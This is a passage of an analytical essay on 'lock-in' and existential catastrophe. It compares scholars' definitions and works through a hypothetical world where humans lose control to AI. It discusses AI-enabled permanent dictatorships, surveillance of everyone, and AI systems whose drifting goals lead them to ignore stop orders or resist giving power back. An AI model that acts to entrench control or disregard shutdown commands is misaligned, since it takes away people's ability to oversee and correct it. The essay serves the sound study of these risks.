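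Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current ideas permanently from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and would still listen to objections. Suppose a dictator and a thoughtful society each ban a religion, and each ban has a 99 per cent chance of lasting. By the probability test, the two bans are equally locked in. But if somebody produced an excellent argument against them, the society might have a 60 per cent chance of lifting its ban, while the dictator would still have only a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

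*AGI and Lock-in* also provides a way to describe that difference. An institution can be stable against some things and not others. For example, its values could be open to change only through certain people's decisions. A verdict can therefore include what a feature is stable against as well as how long it will probably last. Rivals, elections or a single board changing its mind would not change the veto world, but a joint decision by its principals would.

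William MacAskill now rejects the ability test, arguing in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025) that it leaves out people who hold power and shape society as they like indefinitely. Such rulers could change their views and alter society, but they won't. MacAskill considers this one of the central cases that "lock-in" ought to cover. It is hard to disagree, since a dictatorship that lasted a million years would still be a lock-in even if the dictator could have resigned.

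He also criticizes defining lock-in as persistence. A loose standard of persistence counts too many things as lock-in, and a strict one excludes societies stuck in a cycle of booms and busts. Sometimes an early event determines much of what follows even though nothing stays the same. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how well the future went.

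The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* can handle such cases, and MacAskill calls it the best he knows. But he points out that nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. He prefers to ask whether an effect could easily have failed to occur, whether it will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether it predictably changes the expected value of the future. On this approach, lock-in can be partial. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (how spread out the possible outcomes are) to fall by about a third this century.

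His idea of "lock-in escape velocity" shows why it can be hard to say when a lock-in happened. A government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure it for another twenty, then for another forty, and so on. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81 per cent at the start, and rises to 90 per cent if it survives the first period, 95 per cent if it survives the second and 98 per cent if it survives the third, with no single year standing out as the one in which the lock-in happened. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that a society might also lock in its values gradually, over hundreds of years of reflection.

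### Verdicts on the veto world

| Definition of lock-in | Is the loss of control in the veto world locked in? |
|---|---|
| Small inducements cannot dislodge it (Arthur) | Yes, where competition is the obstacle |
| Almost impossible to change (Ord) | Yes for one board alone, doubtful for all principals together |
| A singleton has stable values (Riedel) | No |
| One value system persists for an extremely long time (MacAskill, 2022) | Not as described |
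| Much less uncertainty about the long run (Finnveden and colleagues) | Depends on the recovery chance and on what was likely before |
| Strong, predictable path dependence (MacAskill, 2025) | To some degree, on the same conditions |

The ten shipping companies are locked in, in Arthur's economic sense, even though a government could end the lock-in with a large enough subsidy. Each company can survive a loss of 10 per cent of yearly revenue but would lose 40 per cent by stopping alone. A subsidy of 5 per cent would be too small to help, but one of 30 per cent would let any willing company stop and survive. Once all ten had stopped, each would lose only 4 per cent and would no longer need the subsidy.

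Under Ord's definition, whether the loss is a lock-in depends on whose abilities count, and this difficulty led Finnveden and his co-authors to drop the test. A board can change nothing if stopping would bankrupt its company, but all the principals together could change almost everything, unless mistrust counts as an inability.

The loss is not a lock-in under the value definitions either, but for a different reason. The veto world has thousands of principals and no singleton above them, and its companies, ministries and armies may have quite different goals. If competition eventually left only organisations that put growth above everything else, MacAskill's 2022 definition and the definition of global value lock-in might apply. Riedel's definition still would not apply unless one organisation absorbed or came to rule the rest.

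The probability test is hard to apply because it concerns the long-run outcome, which the principals' failure to act tomorrow does not settle. If the yearly chance of recovery stays constant, even at 1 in 10,000, and people keep control once they have it, they will almost certainly end up in control, so the loss is not locked in. If the chance instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent a year, the probability that the loss is permanent rises from 82 per cent at the start to about 98 per cent after fifty years without a recovery. Most people would probably be willing to call that a lock-in.

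Whether an event locks in a loss of control also depends on how likely the loss already was. Suppose the well-informed observer had given humanity an even chance of long-run control until the last human-run companies closed, and a 2 per cent chance afterwards. The closures would then have locked in the loss. But if competition had made the loss nearly certain from the day AGI appeared, the lock-in would have happened then, and the closures decades later would only have been a result of it. Someone hoping to prevent a lock-in would need to know which of these was true.

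A definition based on the long run can also give surprising results. Suppose an unbreakable treaty obliged the AI systems to return control to people in 500 years and to protect that control from then on. Everyone who lived during those 500 years would suffer a serious loss, but by this definition the treaty would lock in human control.

The probability test gives the same result for the frightened and contented boards if they are equally unlikely to act. Only the contented ones closely resemble MacAskill's rulers, who could change course without losing much but don't want to. Calling the frightened boards "locked in" leaves out the useful fact that they would welcome a way out.

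### Good lock-ins and lock-ins of other things

Some definitions require lock-in to be bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes value lock-in as the danger that harmful or outdated values will persist, especially if people build them into influential AI systems that do not keep learning what society values. This describes a risk reasonably well, but it is a poor general definition, because people would have to agree on which values were harmful before they could agree on whether a lock-in had occurred.

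Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to fix some things, such as basic human rights, for a very long time. They add that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They most favour institutions that resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A permanent guarantee of free elections, for instance, would let later generations decide nearly everything else, whereas even a vote could not lift a permanent ban on slavery. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly hopes that humanity will reach a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can work out what is good before they fix anything in place.

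Even a guarantee of free elections is one generation's decision about how later ones may decide. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values can seem reckless, since fascists might take over later, but that a fascist would reason the same way about liberal democracy. Knowing that people sincerely believe in the values they are locking in is therefore little help in telling good lock-ins from bad ones. It seems better to ask whether later generations could find and correct a mistake.

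Lock-in need not involve control. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term for a single AI model whose characteristics become hard to change, so that, for example, it keeps refusing the same requests unless developers retrain it heavily or accept that it becomes less capable. Such a model might be easier for humans to control if the locked-in characteristic were its tendency to stop when told.

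*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns the lock-in of beliefs. People learn from AI systems, which learn in turn from what people write, so each side can mistake its own opinion, repeated back by the other, for new evidence. The paper proves that when this feedback is strong enough, the group is certain to settle on a confident false belief. In a group of 101, this happens if people and the AI discount each other's reported beliefs by less than a factor of ten. The paper acknowledges that other forces pull the group back towards the truth. But if those forces failed, people might keep full practical control, use their vetoes every week and still act on the same false belief for generations.

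The reverse can also happen, with humans permanently losing control while the values that shape the future stay open. Suppose people irrevocably hand over power to thousands of AI systems that have different values and go on arguing, trading and changing their minds. The loss of human control would be permanent, and it would be locked in if it had been avoidable beforehand. But even the well-informed observer might be unable to say whether the systems would end up treating people well.

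## Judging whether anything could keep control out of human hands

Calling a loss of control permanent implies that some arrangement could keep people from regaining it for the rest of humanity's future. For an arrangement to have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of collapse must be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. No government in history has come close to that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would nonetheless make such stability feasible. They think an institution with fixed values could pursue them for at least millions of years if most of the leading economic and military powers backed it and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

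### Building an institution that lasts

The founders would first need a record of what they wanted. A written constitution has too little detail to settle cases its drafters never imagined. An AGI could spend a long time discussing hard cases with the founders and then judge new ones as they would have. If engineers learned to emulate human brains, later generations could ask copies of the founders' minds.

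Digital records can also survive almost unchanged. A machine that keeps several copies of each bit can compare them and accept the value that most of them hold. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003

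Adding copies shrinks the error very quickly:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million |

If a mind of a trillion bits were stored in 31 copies and repaired every year, the chance of even one lasting error in a million years would be about 1 in 400,000. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar results with much less storage.

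A majority vote protects only against independent errors. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, it will probably happen within a million years, however many copies there are. The institution would therefore scatter its copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

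The AI systems that ran the institution would also have to keep acting on the record. Finnveden and his co-authors think this requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be good enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. If nobody solves alignment in time, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so humans would lose control in that case too.

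Even a well-aligned system might change its values as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could keep an untouched original and start it afresh for each important decision. It could also start several copies, tell them the facts in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. It could reset routine systems often, and have less experienced copies supervise the systems that need to learn a lot.

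These checks would fail if a single argument persuaded every copy, because none would be left to vote against the change. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy or technology, though halting technology too early could leave it stuck on a planet that will eventually become uninhabitable.

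Natural disasters seem a smaller problem. The paper cites Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. AI systems should do much better, partly because they do not catch diseases. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sun for a few years, and machines could also run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

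The remaining threat comes from rivals. The argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. At the extreme, this institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people all year would have cost about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. But computing prices have fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $3 trillion after three decades. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. The argument is least certain on hacking, which might do more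 damage in a world with such centralised power.

They are more confident about some steps than others:

| Claim | The authors' confidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions could store complex values without loss | Seems solid |
| AI systems could pursue those values without drifting | Somewhat less certain, but more likely than not |
| A dominant institution could survive disasters and rivals | Seems solid |
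| A society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A society could stay stable for a trillion years, if it met no aliens | More likely than not, and at least 20 per cent |

They are most confident about the shorter period because a society can last millions of years on Earth without making any progress. They think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent for the trillion-year claim. They know of no credible objection to total stability but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

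### Why earlier regimes did not last

Rulers have hoped to found everlasting regimes, but all of those regimes have fallen or changed. Finnveden and his co-authors discuss four causes of this instability and expect AGI to weaken each one.

Foreign intervention has ended some regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. A world government would have no foreign enemies. No world government has ever existed, but that is only weak evidence against one, because it has only recently become technically possible.

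New technology has also changed people's values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once there was nothing important left to invent. Even before then, a coalition with vast numbers of loyal AI systems might be too far ahead for any invention to topple it. Revolts, meanwhile, often succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside, and automated forces would do neither.

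There is less agreement about ageing and succession. The economist Bryan Caplan, in extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), calls succession the key to a totalitarian state's longevity. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan's view is that past totalitarian regimes ended through such successions or military defeat. Future leaders who learn about freer countries may lose faith in their own system, but a regime that shields them from outside influences risks falling behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps solve succession as the great technological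 danger.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. Their guest, Anders Sandberg, disagrees. He used databases of political leaders to model how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. In his model, authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule only about four years longer on average than the roughly 12 years they rule now. New dictators are in great danger until they have got rid of their competitors, after which the risk stays low and then slowly rises. Most lose power to the people around them, and few die in bed.

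*When Dictators Die* finds that a dictator's death in office does not generally lead to regime change. Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. Longer lives may explain this, but he also examines whether dictators have become better at holding on to power.

Caplan and Sandberg disagree less than it seems. Caplan looks at how a few totalitarian regimes changed, while Sandberg looks at how long the average authoritarian leader rules. An average can also hide extreme cases. If 98 out of 100 ageless dictators ruled for 12 years and the other two for 212, the average would be 16 years, which matches Sandberg's estimate. Data on mortal dictators can hardly rule this out. Sandberg's explanation of how dictators fall also points to a danger other than long life. If generals and ministers are the main threat to a dictator, replacing them with loyal AI systems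 could make him much safer.

### Routes that need no police state

MacAskill describes other ways early events could shape the whole future. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects could then support him sincerely, so he would not need to watch them. A free society could also stop making moral progress if that progress depends on new generations growing up with different views and parents choose their children's convictions.

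People might modify themselves too. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. Someone who modified himself to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey would have no reason to undo the change. This would matter most if such people held power for a very long time.

A lasting order doesn't need a single ruler either. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, and remained so, a balance of power could last indefinitely. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them. He expects settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate technological progress. Sending small craft to every star system in the galaxy, and to all the other galaxies within reach, would probably take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

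A ruler would not need any of these technologies at the start. Because of "lock-in escape velocity", the point of no return could come well before permanent control is possible. One suggestion is that even the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values.

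MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. If the variance fell by a third, then by 2100 a well-informed observer might put the chance of the good future at about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent, instead of 50. That would be a big change, but it would leave a lot undecided. The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement and does not come from a formal model. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, so it is weak evidence of how likely people are to lose control.

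### Objections from history, drift and competition

Civilisation has always been in flux, but that does not guarantee that it always will be. MacAskill answers sceptics of lock-in by comparing civilisation to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. The comparison does not show that civilisation will settle too. The case for expecting that depends on the technologies that he and Finnveden's group describe.

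Finnveden and his co-authors add that even a small yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up to a large one over time. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having entered one is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent after ten thousand. But people might stay in control in some of these states, so the argument does not show that they will lose it.

Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it still "rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that AGI designers could separate a system's values from the rest of its thinking. The reset originals are a partial answer, because no firm or nation has been able to consult an unchanged copy of its founders. But constant resets and bans on dangerous ideas would make an institution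 slower to learn, so this defence against drift would be viable only if the institution had no serious rivals.

Hanson doubts that dominance will come about. He finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another, and he is sceptical of scenarios in which one AI rapidly overtakes everyone else. He worries more that a central power set up to limit competition would itself freeze values. He thinks even a power that ruled the Earth for ages would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors agree that aliens are most likely to upset an otherwise locked-in world. They reply to the point about competition that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, in which case no set of values would have much of an advantage.

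Even if Hanson is right, people might not regain control. AI-run organisations with different values could keep replacing one another for millions of years without any of them giving decisions back to humans. His objections count strongly against value lock-in but less so against permanent disempowerment.

### Later events that cancel earlier ones

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines whether our effects on the far future last long enough to matter more than the good we can do now. He compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on reducing existential risk. The second choice slightly raises the chance that civilisation will still exist in a thousand years. That benefit lasts until a later event cancels it: another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise where the old one would have died out.

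If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the benefit has a probability of *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> of lasting *t* years. For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the expected value of reducing the risk is then roughly

*pv*/*r*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *v* is the value of civilisation per year. Tarsney's unit of value is what the health spending would achieve, which is about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately uses cautious figures, with *p* at 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> and *v* at 600,000. Reducing existential risk is then the better choice only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 80 million years or so. If civilisation spreads through space, there is much more to gain from its survival, and the threshold rises to about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

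The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If *p* were 10<sup>−10</sup> and an Earth-bound civilisation produced a hundred times as much value, the threshold would be about 0.006, or one event every 170 years. Tarsney does not estimate *r*. He thinks it is probably below 0.01 a year, but cannot rule out values so small that they would hardly matter over trillions of years. His model is therefore compatible with the argument by Finnveden and his co-authors that a determined institution could reduce its rate of disruption to nearly zero.

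Tarsney also points out that preventing a loss of human control makes a permanent difference only if the loss would have lasted and people would then keep control. If competition between companies would take control away two centuries later anyway, prevention gains people two more centuries of it. That would be well worth having, but the distant future would be much the same.

### What carries over to the veto world

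In the veto world, nobody is trying to preserve a constitution, the AI systems stop when told to, and no institution watches people to prevent them from organising. So the argument from dominance, which describes the biggest obstacle to a recovery, does not apply.

The arguments about storage and disasters partly apply here. Companies would back up their AI systems for ordinary commercial reasons, so a fire or an earthquake would be unlikely to return control to people. But nobody would routinely check the systems against reset originals, and the systems' goals might drift. Drift could make them ignore stop orders or make some of them more willing to give up power.

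In one respect, permanence is easier to achieve without a ruler, because less has to stay the same. A ruler who wants to preserve particular values fails if those values change, but human control can remain lost however often the AI systems change what they value and how they organise the economy.

Succession would not help much either. If the veto world's thousand most important principals each served for ten years, a hundred new ones would take office every year, but they would face the same competitors as their predecessors and would probably leave the veto unused too. New technology is more promising. Better backups or faster training could make the disruption of stopping the AI systems bearable, although other inventions could deepen people's dependence on them.

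Finnveden and his co-authors think values might also stabilise without much deliberate effort if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer aged, anyone could cheaply and stably align AI with any goal, and AI systems were equally effective whatever their goals. The veto world meets at most the third of these conditions. Competition and the losses that stopping would bring are the main things keeping people from regaining control there, and both could change.

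Space settlement could make the loss permanent by accident. One of the paper's examples of lock-in is independent groups sending waves of settlers in different directions, after which worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible. If AI-run companies launched probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the principals agreed to recall them ten years later, an order sent at light speed would take another 990 years to reach a probe still in flight.

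A head of government might also seize power in the veto world. Its armies and ministries already run on obedient AI, which would provide many of the necessary tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Finnveden and his co-authors think that leaders facing such rapid change might have to make society much more stable just to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on AI systems, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort. This would return control from the AI systems to the ruler, but not to anyone else.

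## Choosing a definition of existential catastrophe

If a head of government seized the veto world's obedient armies and ministries, the new regime might last ten years or a million. Whether the seizure would be an existential catastrophe depends on how long the regime was likely to last, how bad life under it would be, and how we define the term. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares four kinds of definition, based on extinction, the value that humanity's future actually loses, the expected value it loses, and the potential it loses.

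Under all of these definitions, an existential risk is the risk that an existential catastrophe will occur. Writers sometimes confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper in which each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This presumably meant that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause human extinction. Read literally, it would mean that nearly all of them carry no risk of extinction.

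### Extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity extinct only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a population that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct.

Greaves finds two faults with the simple definition. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, and extinction would not be a catastrophe if it came as late as physics allows. Second, extinction would not be a catastrophe if people evolved into a new species, or if other beings with human-like intelligence and capacity for welfare took their place. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Descendants on other planets would count as survivors, but unrelated aliens would not.

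The amended version still misses cases that worry people as much as extinction does. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. After thousands of years, a supervolcano erupts and makes farming impossible for decades, and everyone dies. An extinction definition dates the catastrophe to the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would date it to the takeover, because after that extinction was only a matter of time. Greaves adds a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed without bringing extinction any closer. The veto world would not qualify either, however long it lasted, because everyone in it survives.

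Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless like the clarity of the extinction definition, and they recommend the term "extinction risk" when a writer means only extinction.

In her other definitions, Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny that, and they would need a different benchmark. People who judge events only by their effects on particular people may see little wrong with failing to create future generations. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think that other animals would be better off without humans.

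### Value actually lost

Under the second kind of definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys a large part of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity died out immediately and painlessly.

Under this definition, nobody could be sure at the time whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe. Suppose a regime seizes the world in 2100 and has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. In 2101 people could say only that the takeover was 99 per cent likely to have been an existential catastrophe. If they overthrew the regime in 2110 and recovered fully, the takeover would not have been one. This uncertainty matters less than it seems, because existential risk would still be a matter of probability, and making such a takeover less likely would still reduce that risk.

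The definition also covers some innocent events. Greaves imagines helping someone across a road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later it leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. The help would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this only "arguably a little strange", since refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster and nobody would have had a reason to do either.

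Counting only the harm that an event could predictably cause is a better way to exclude the road crossing than counting only the harm contained in the event itself, in the way that the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. Most of the harm done by a permanent dictatorship, or by extinction, is spread over the whole of the future, so counting only contained harm would exclude the clearest cases of existential catastrophe. But if the definition depends on predictability, it is simpler to put probabilities into it.

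### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine two regimes that take over the Earth. The first leaves humanity no chance of escape, and the second leaves a slight one. It seems wrong to deny that the second takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as the first. But if an existential catastrophe has to be a permanent loss, it would be odd to call the second takeover one if humanity escaped and recovered. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys most, or at least a large part, of the future's expected value.

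Greaves turns this into a test that compares the loss with the loss from extinction. An event is an existential catastrophe if

*V*<sub>before</sub> − *V*<sub>after</sub> > α(*V*<sub>before</sub> − *V*<sub>extinct</sub>)

where *V*<sub>before</sub> is the expected value of the future without taking the event into account, *V*<sub>after</sub> is its expected value given the event, *V*<sub>extinct</sub> is its value if humanity dies out at once, and α is the threshold. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

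She has her own version of the second regime, which she calls a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, and puts the chance of overthrowing it at about 1 per cent. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future locked under the regime 0.1 and extinction 0, and suppose people were certain of a free future until the takeover. After it, the future is worth

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1

which is a loss of about 99 per cent. If the chance of escape were 40 per cent, the future would still be worth about 40, and the choice of threshold would settle the matter.

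| Event | Value before | Value after | Loss | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a 1% chance of escape | 100 | 1.1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover with a 40% chance of escape | 100 | 40 | 60% | Yes | No |
| The 1% chance later closes | 1.1 | 0.1 | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| The 40% chance later closes | 40 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | Yes | Yes |

The formula includes extinction so that the result does not depend on where zero is set on the value scale. If someone added 1,000 to all the values, the takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape would reduce the value of the future from 1,100 to about 1,001. That is a loss of 9 per cent of the total value, but still 99 per cent of the 100 that extinction would destroy.

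When the 1 per cent chance of escape disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this result. But the first catastrophe destroyed 99 points of value and the second destroys only 1, so counting catastrophes is a poor way to measure harm. The result depends on life under the regime being almost worthless. If a locked-in future were worth 5 points, losing the chance of escape would reduce the value of the future from about 6 to 5, a loss of 16 per cent, which is too small to count as a second catastrophe.

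If people escape, the value of the future rises from 1.1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest the origin of life as an earlier example. With both terms, one can say that the takeover was a catastrophe worth almost any effort to prevent, and that humanity then had an equally large piece of luck.

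The test's result depends on how likely the takeover already was. Suppose people had expected the takeover for years, and on the day before it only a 2 per cent chance of a free future remained. The takeover would reduce the expected value of the future from about 2.1 to 1.1. This 48 per cent loss falls short of both thresholds, so the catastrophe must be the earlier events that made the takeover so likely.

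Gradual disempowerment makes this problem worse because there may be no single catastrophic event. If people handed over control in a hundred steps, each of which destroyed 5 per cent of the remaining value, they would lose more than 99 per cent of the original value without any step being a catastrophe. It seems best to apply the test to the whole process as one event. Convergence Analysis also argues that an existential catastrophe can be slow, and that people living through it may not recognise it as one.

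Any threshold also leaves out smaller losses that may matter more. Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests this rule on a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently make society more authoritarian and so reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet someone following the rule would choose the world government. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between.

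### Learning of a catastrophe and causing one

An expected value depends on whose probabilities go into it. Greaves shows why this matters with a case she calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows this.

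If we define a catastrophe as an event after which people expect much less of the future, neither the secret lock-in nor extinction qualifies. Nobody outside the inner circle has any evidence of the lock-in, and extinction leaves nobody to change their expectations.

Another approach is to ask how good the future would look to someone who learned that the event had happened. This handles extinction, but it goes wrong when the resistance finds a document proving that the regime is permanent. Suppose people had thought permanence 20 per cent likely and had otherwise expected to win their freedom. On their evidence the future was worth

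0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 80

and once they have read the document it is worth 0.1. Finding the document would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, although the regime was just as permanent the day before. A doctor's diagnosis can similarly reduce a patient's life expectancy from thirty years to one without shortening her life by a day.

Greaves therefore separates what an event reveals from what it causes. Her method, counterfactual imaging, holds fixed whatever the event would not affect. Finding the document would not change whether the regime is permanent. If the regime is not permanent, people would still win their freedom, and a document claiming otherwise would be misleading. The probabilities stay at 20 and 80 per cent, so the expected value stays at about 80 and the discovery is not a catastrophe. The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.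 In that problem, taking only one of two boxes is a sign that a predictor has already put a fortune in it, but does not cause the fortune to be there.

The method requires care in describing the event. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", and the evidence beforehand suggests that such a regime has only a 20 per cent chance of lasting, the expected loss is about 20 per cent and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. If the event is "a permanent dictatorship takes over", the loss is nearly total. An investigator of the veto world would likewise have to choose whether to judge "people hand their institutions to AI" or "people hand their institutions to AI and never get them back".

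Greaves grants that someone could reasonably call the discovery a catastrophe. This need not waste anyone's effort, because people cannot make bad news less likely without also giving up their chance of good news. But it invites the bad inference that people could keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. A reader pointed out this implication in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, and a co-author replied that the paper specified objective probabilities to avoid counting such discoveries as catastrophes.

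Objective probabilities would solve the problem, since the chance that the regime lasts could be close to 1 whether or not anyone knows it, but it is hard to say what they are. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, whatever happens always had a probability of 1. Greaves answers that there is still a good sense in which an ordinary coin has an even chance of landing heads, and that President Kennedy could sensibly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which level we should use to define the chances. She leans towards evidential probabilities, those that the available evidence supports.

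Her choice also has a drawback. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. The evidence available in 2023 already includes the takeover, so taking it into account again changes nothing, and the takeover doesn't seem to count as a catastrophe. One answer is to judge the takeover on the evidence people had before it happened. Anyone judging the veto world in its thirtieth year would likewise have to use what people knew before they gave up control.

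### Potential lost

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord's shorter definition refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

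Bostrom distinguishes four ways this can happen, using the idea of technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could feasibly achieve:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it. |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". |
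| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin. |

"Dismally" means that humanity can achieve only a small part of the value that was possible, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this. The veto world could be a flawed realisation if its AI systems developed every useful technology but did little of value with it.

Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague. Convergence Analysis quotes him as including cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, as long as most of humanity's potential is gone. He would also include an event that only locked in the present state of civilisation, if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time but may lose most of what her life could have been.

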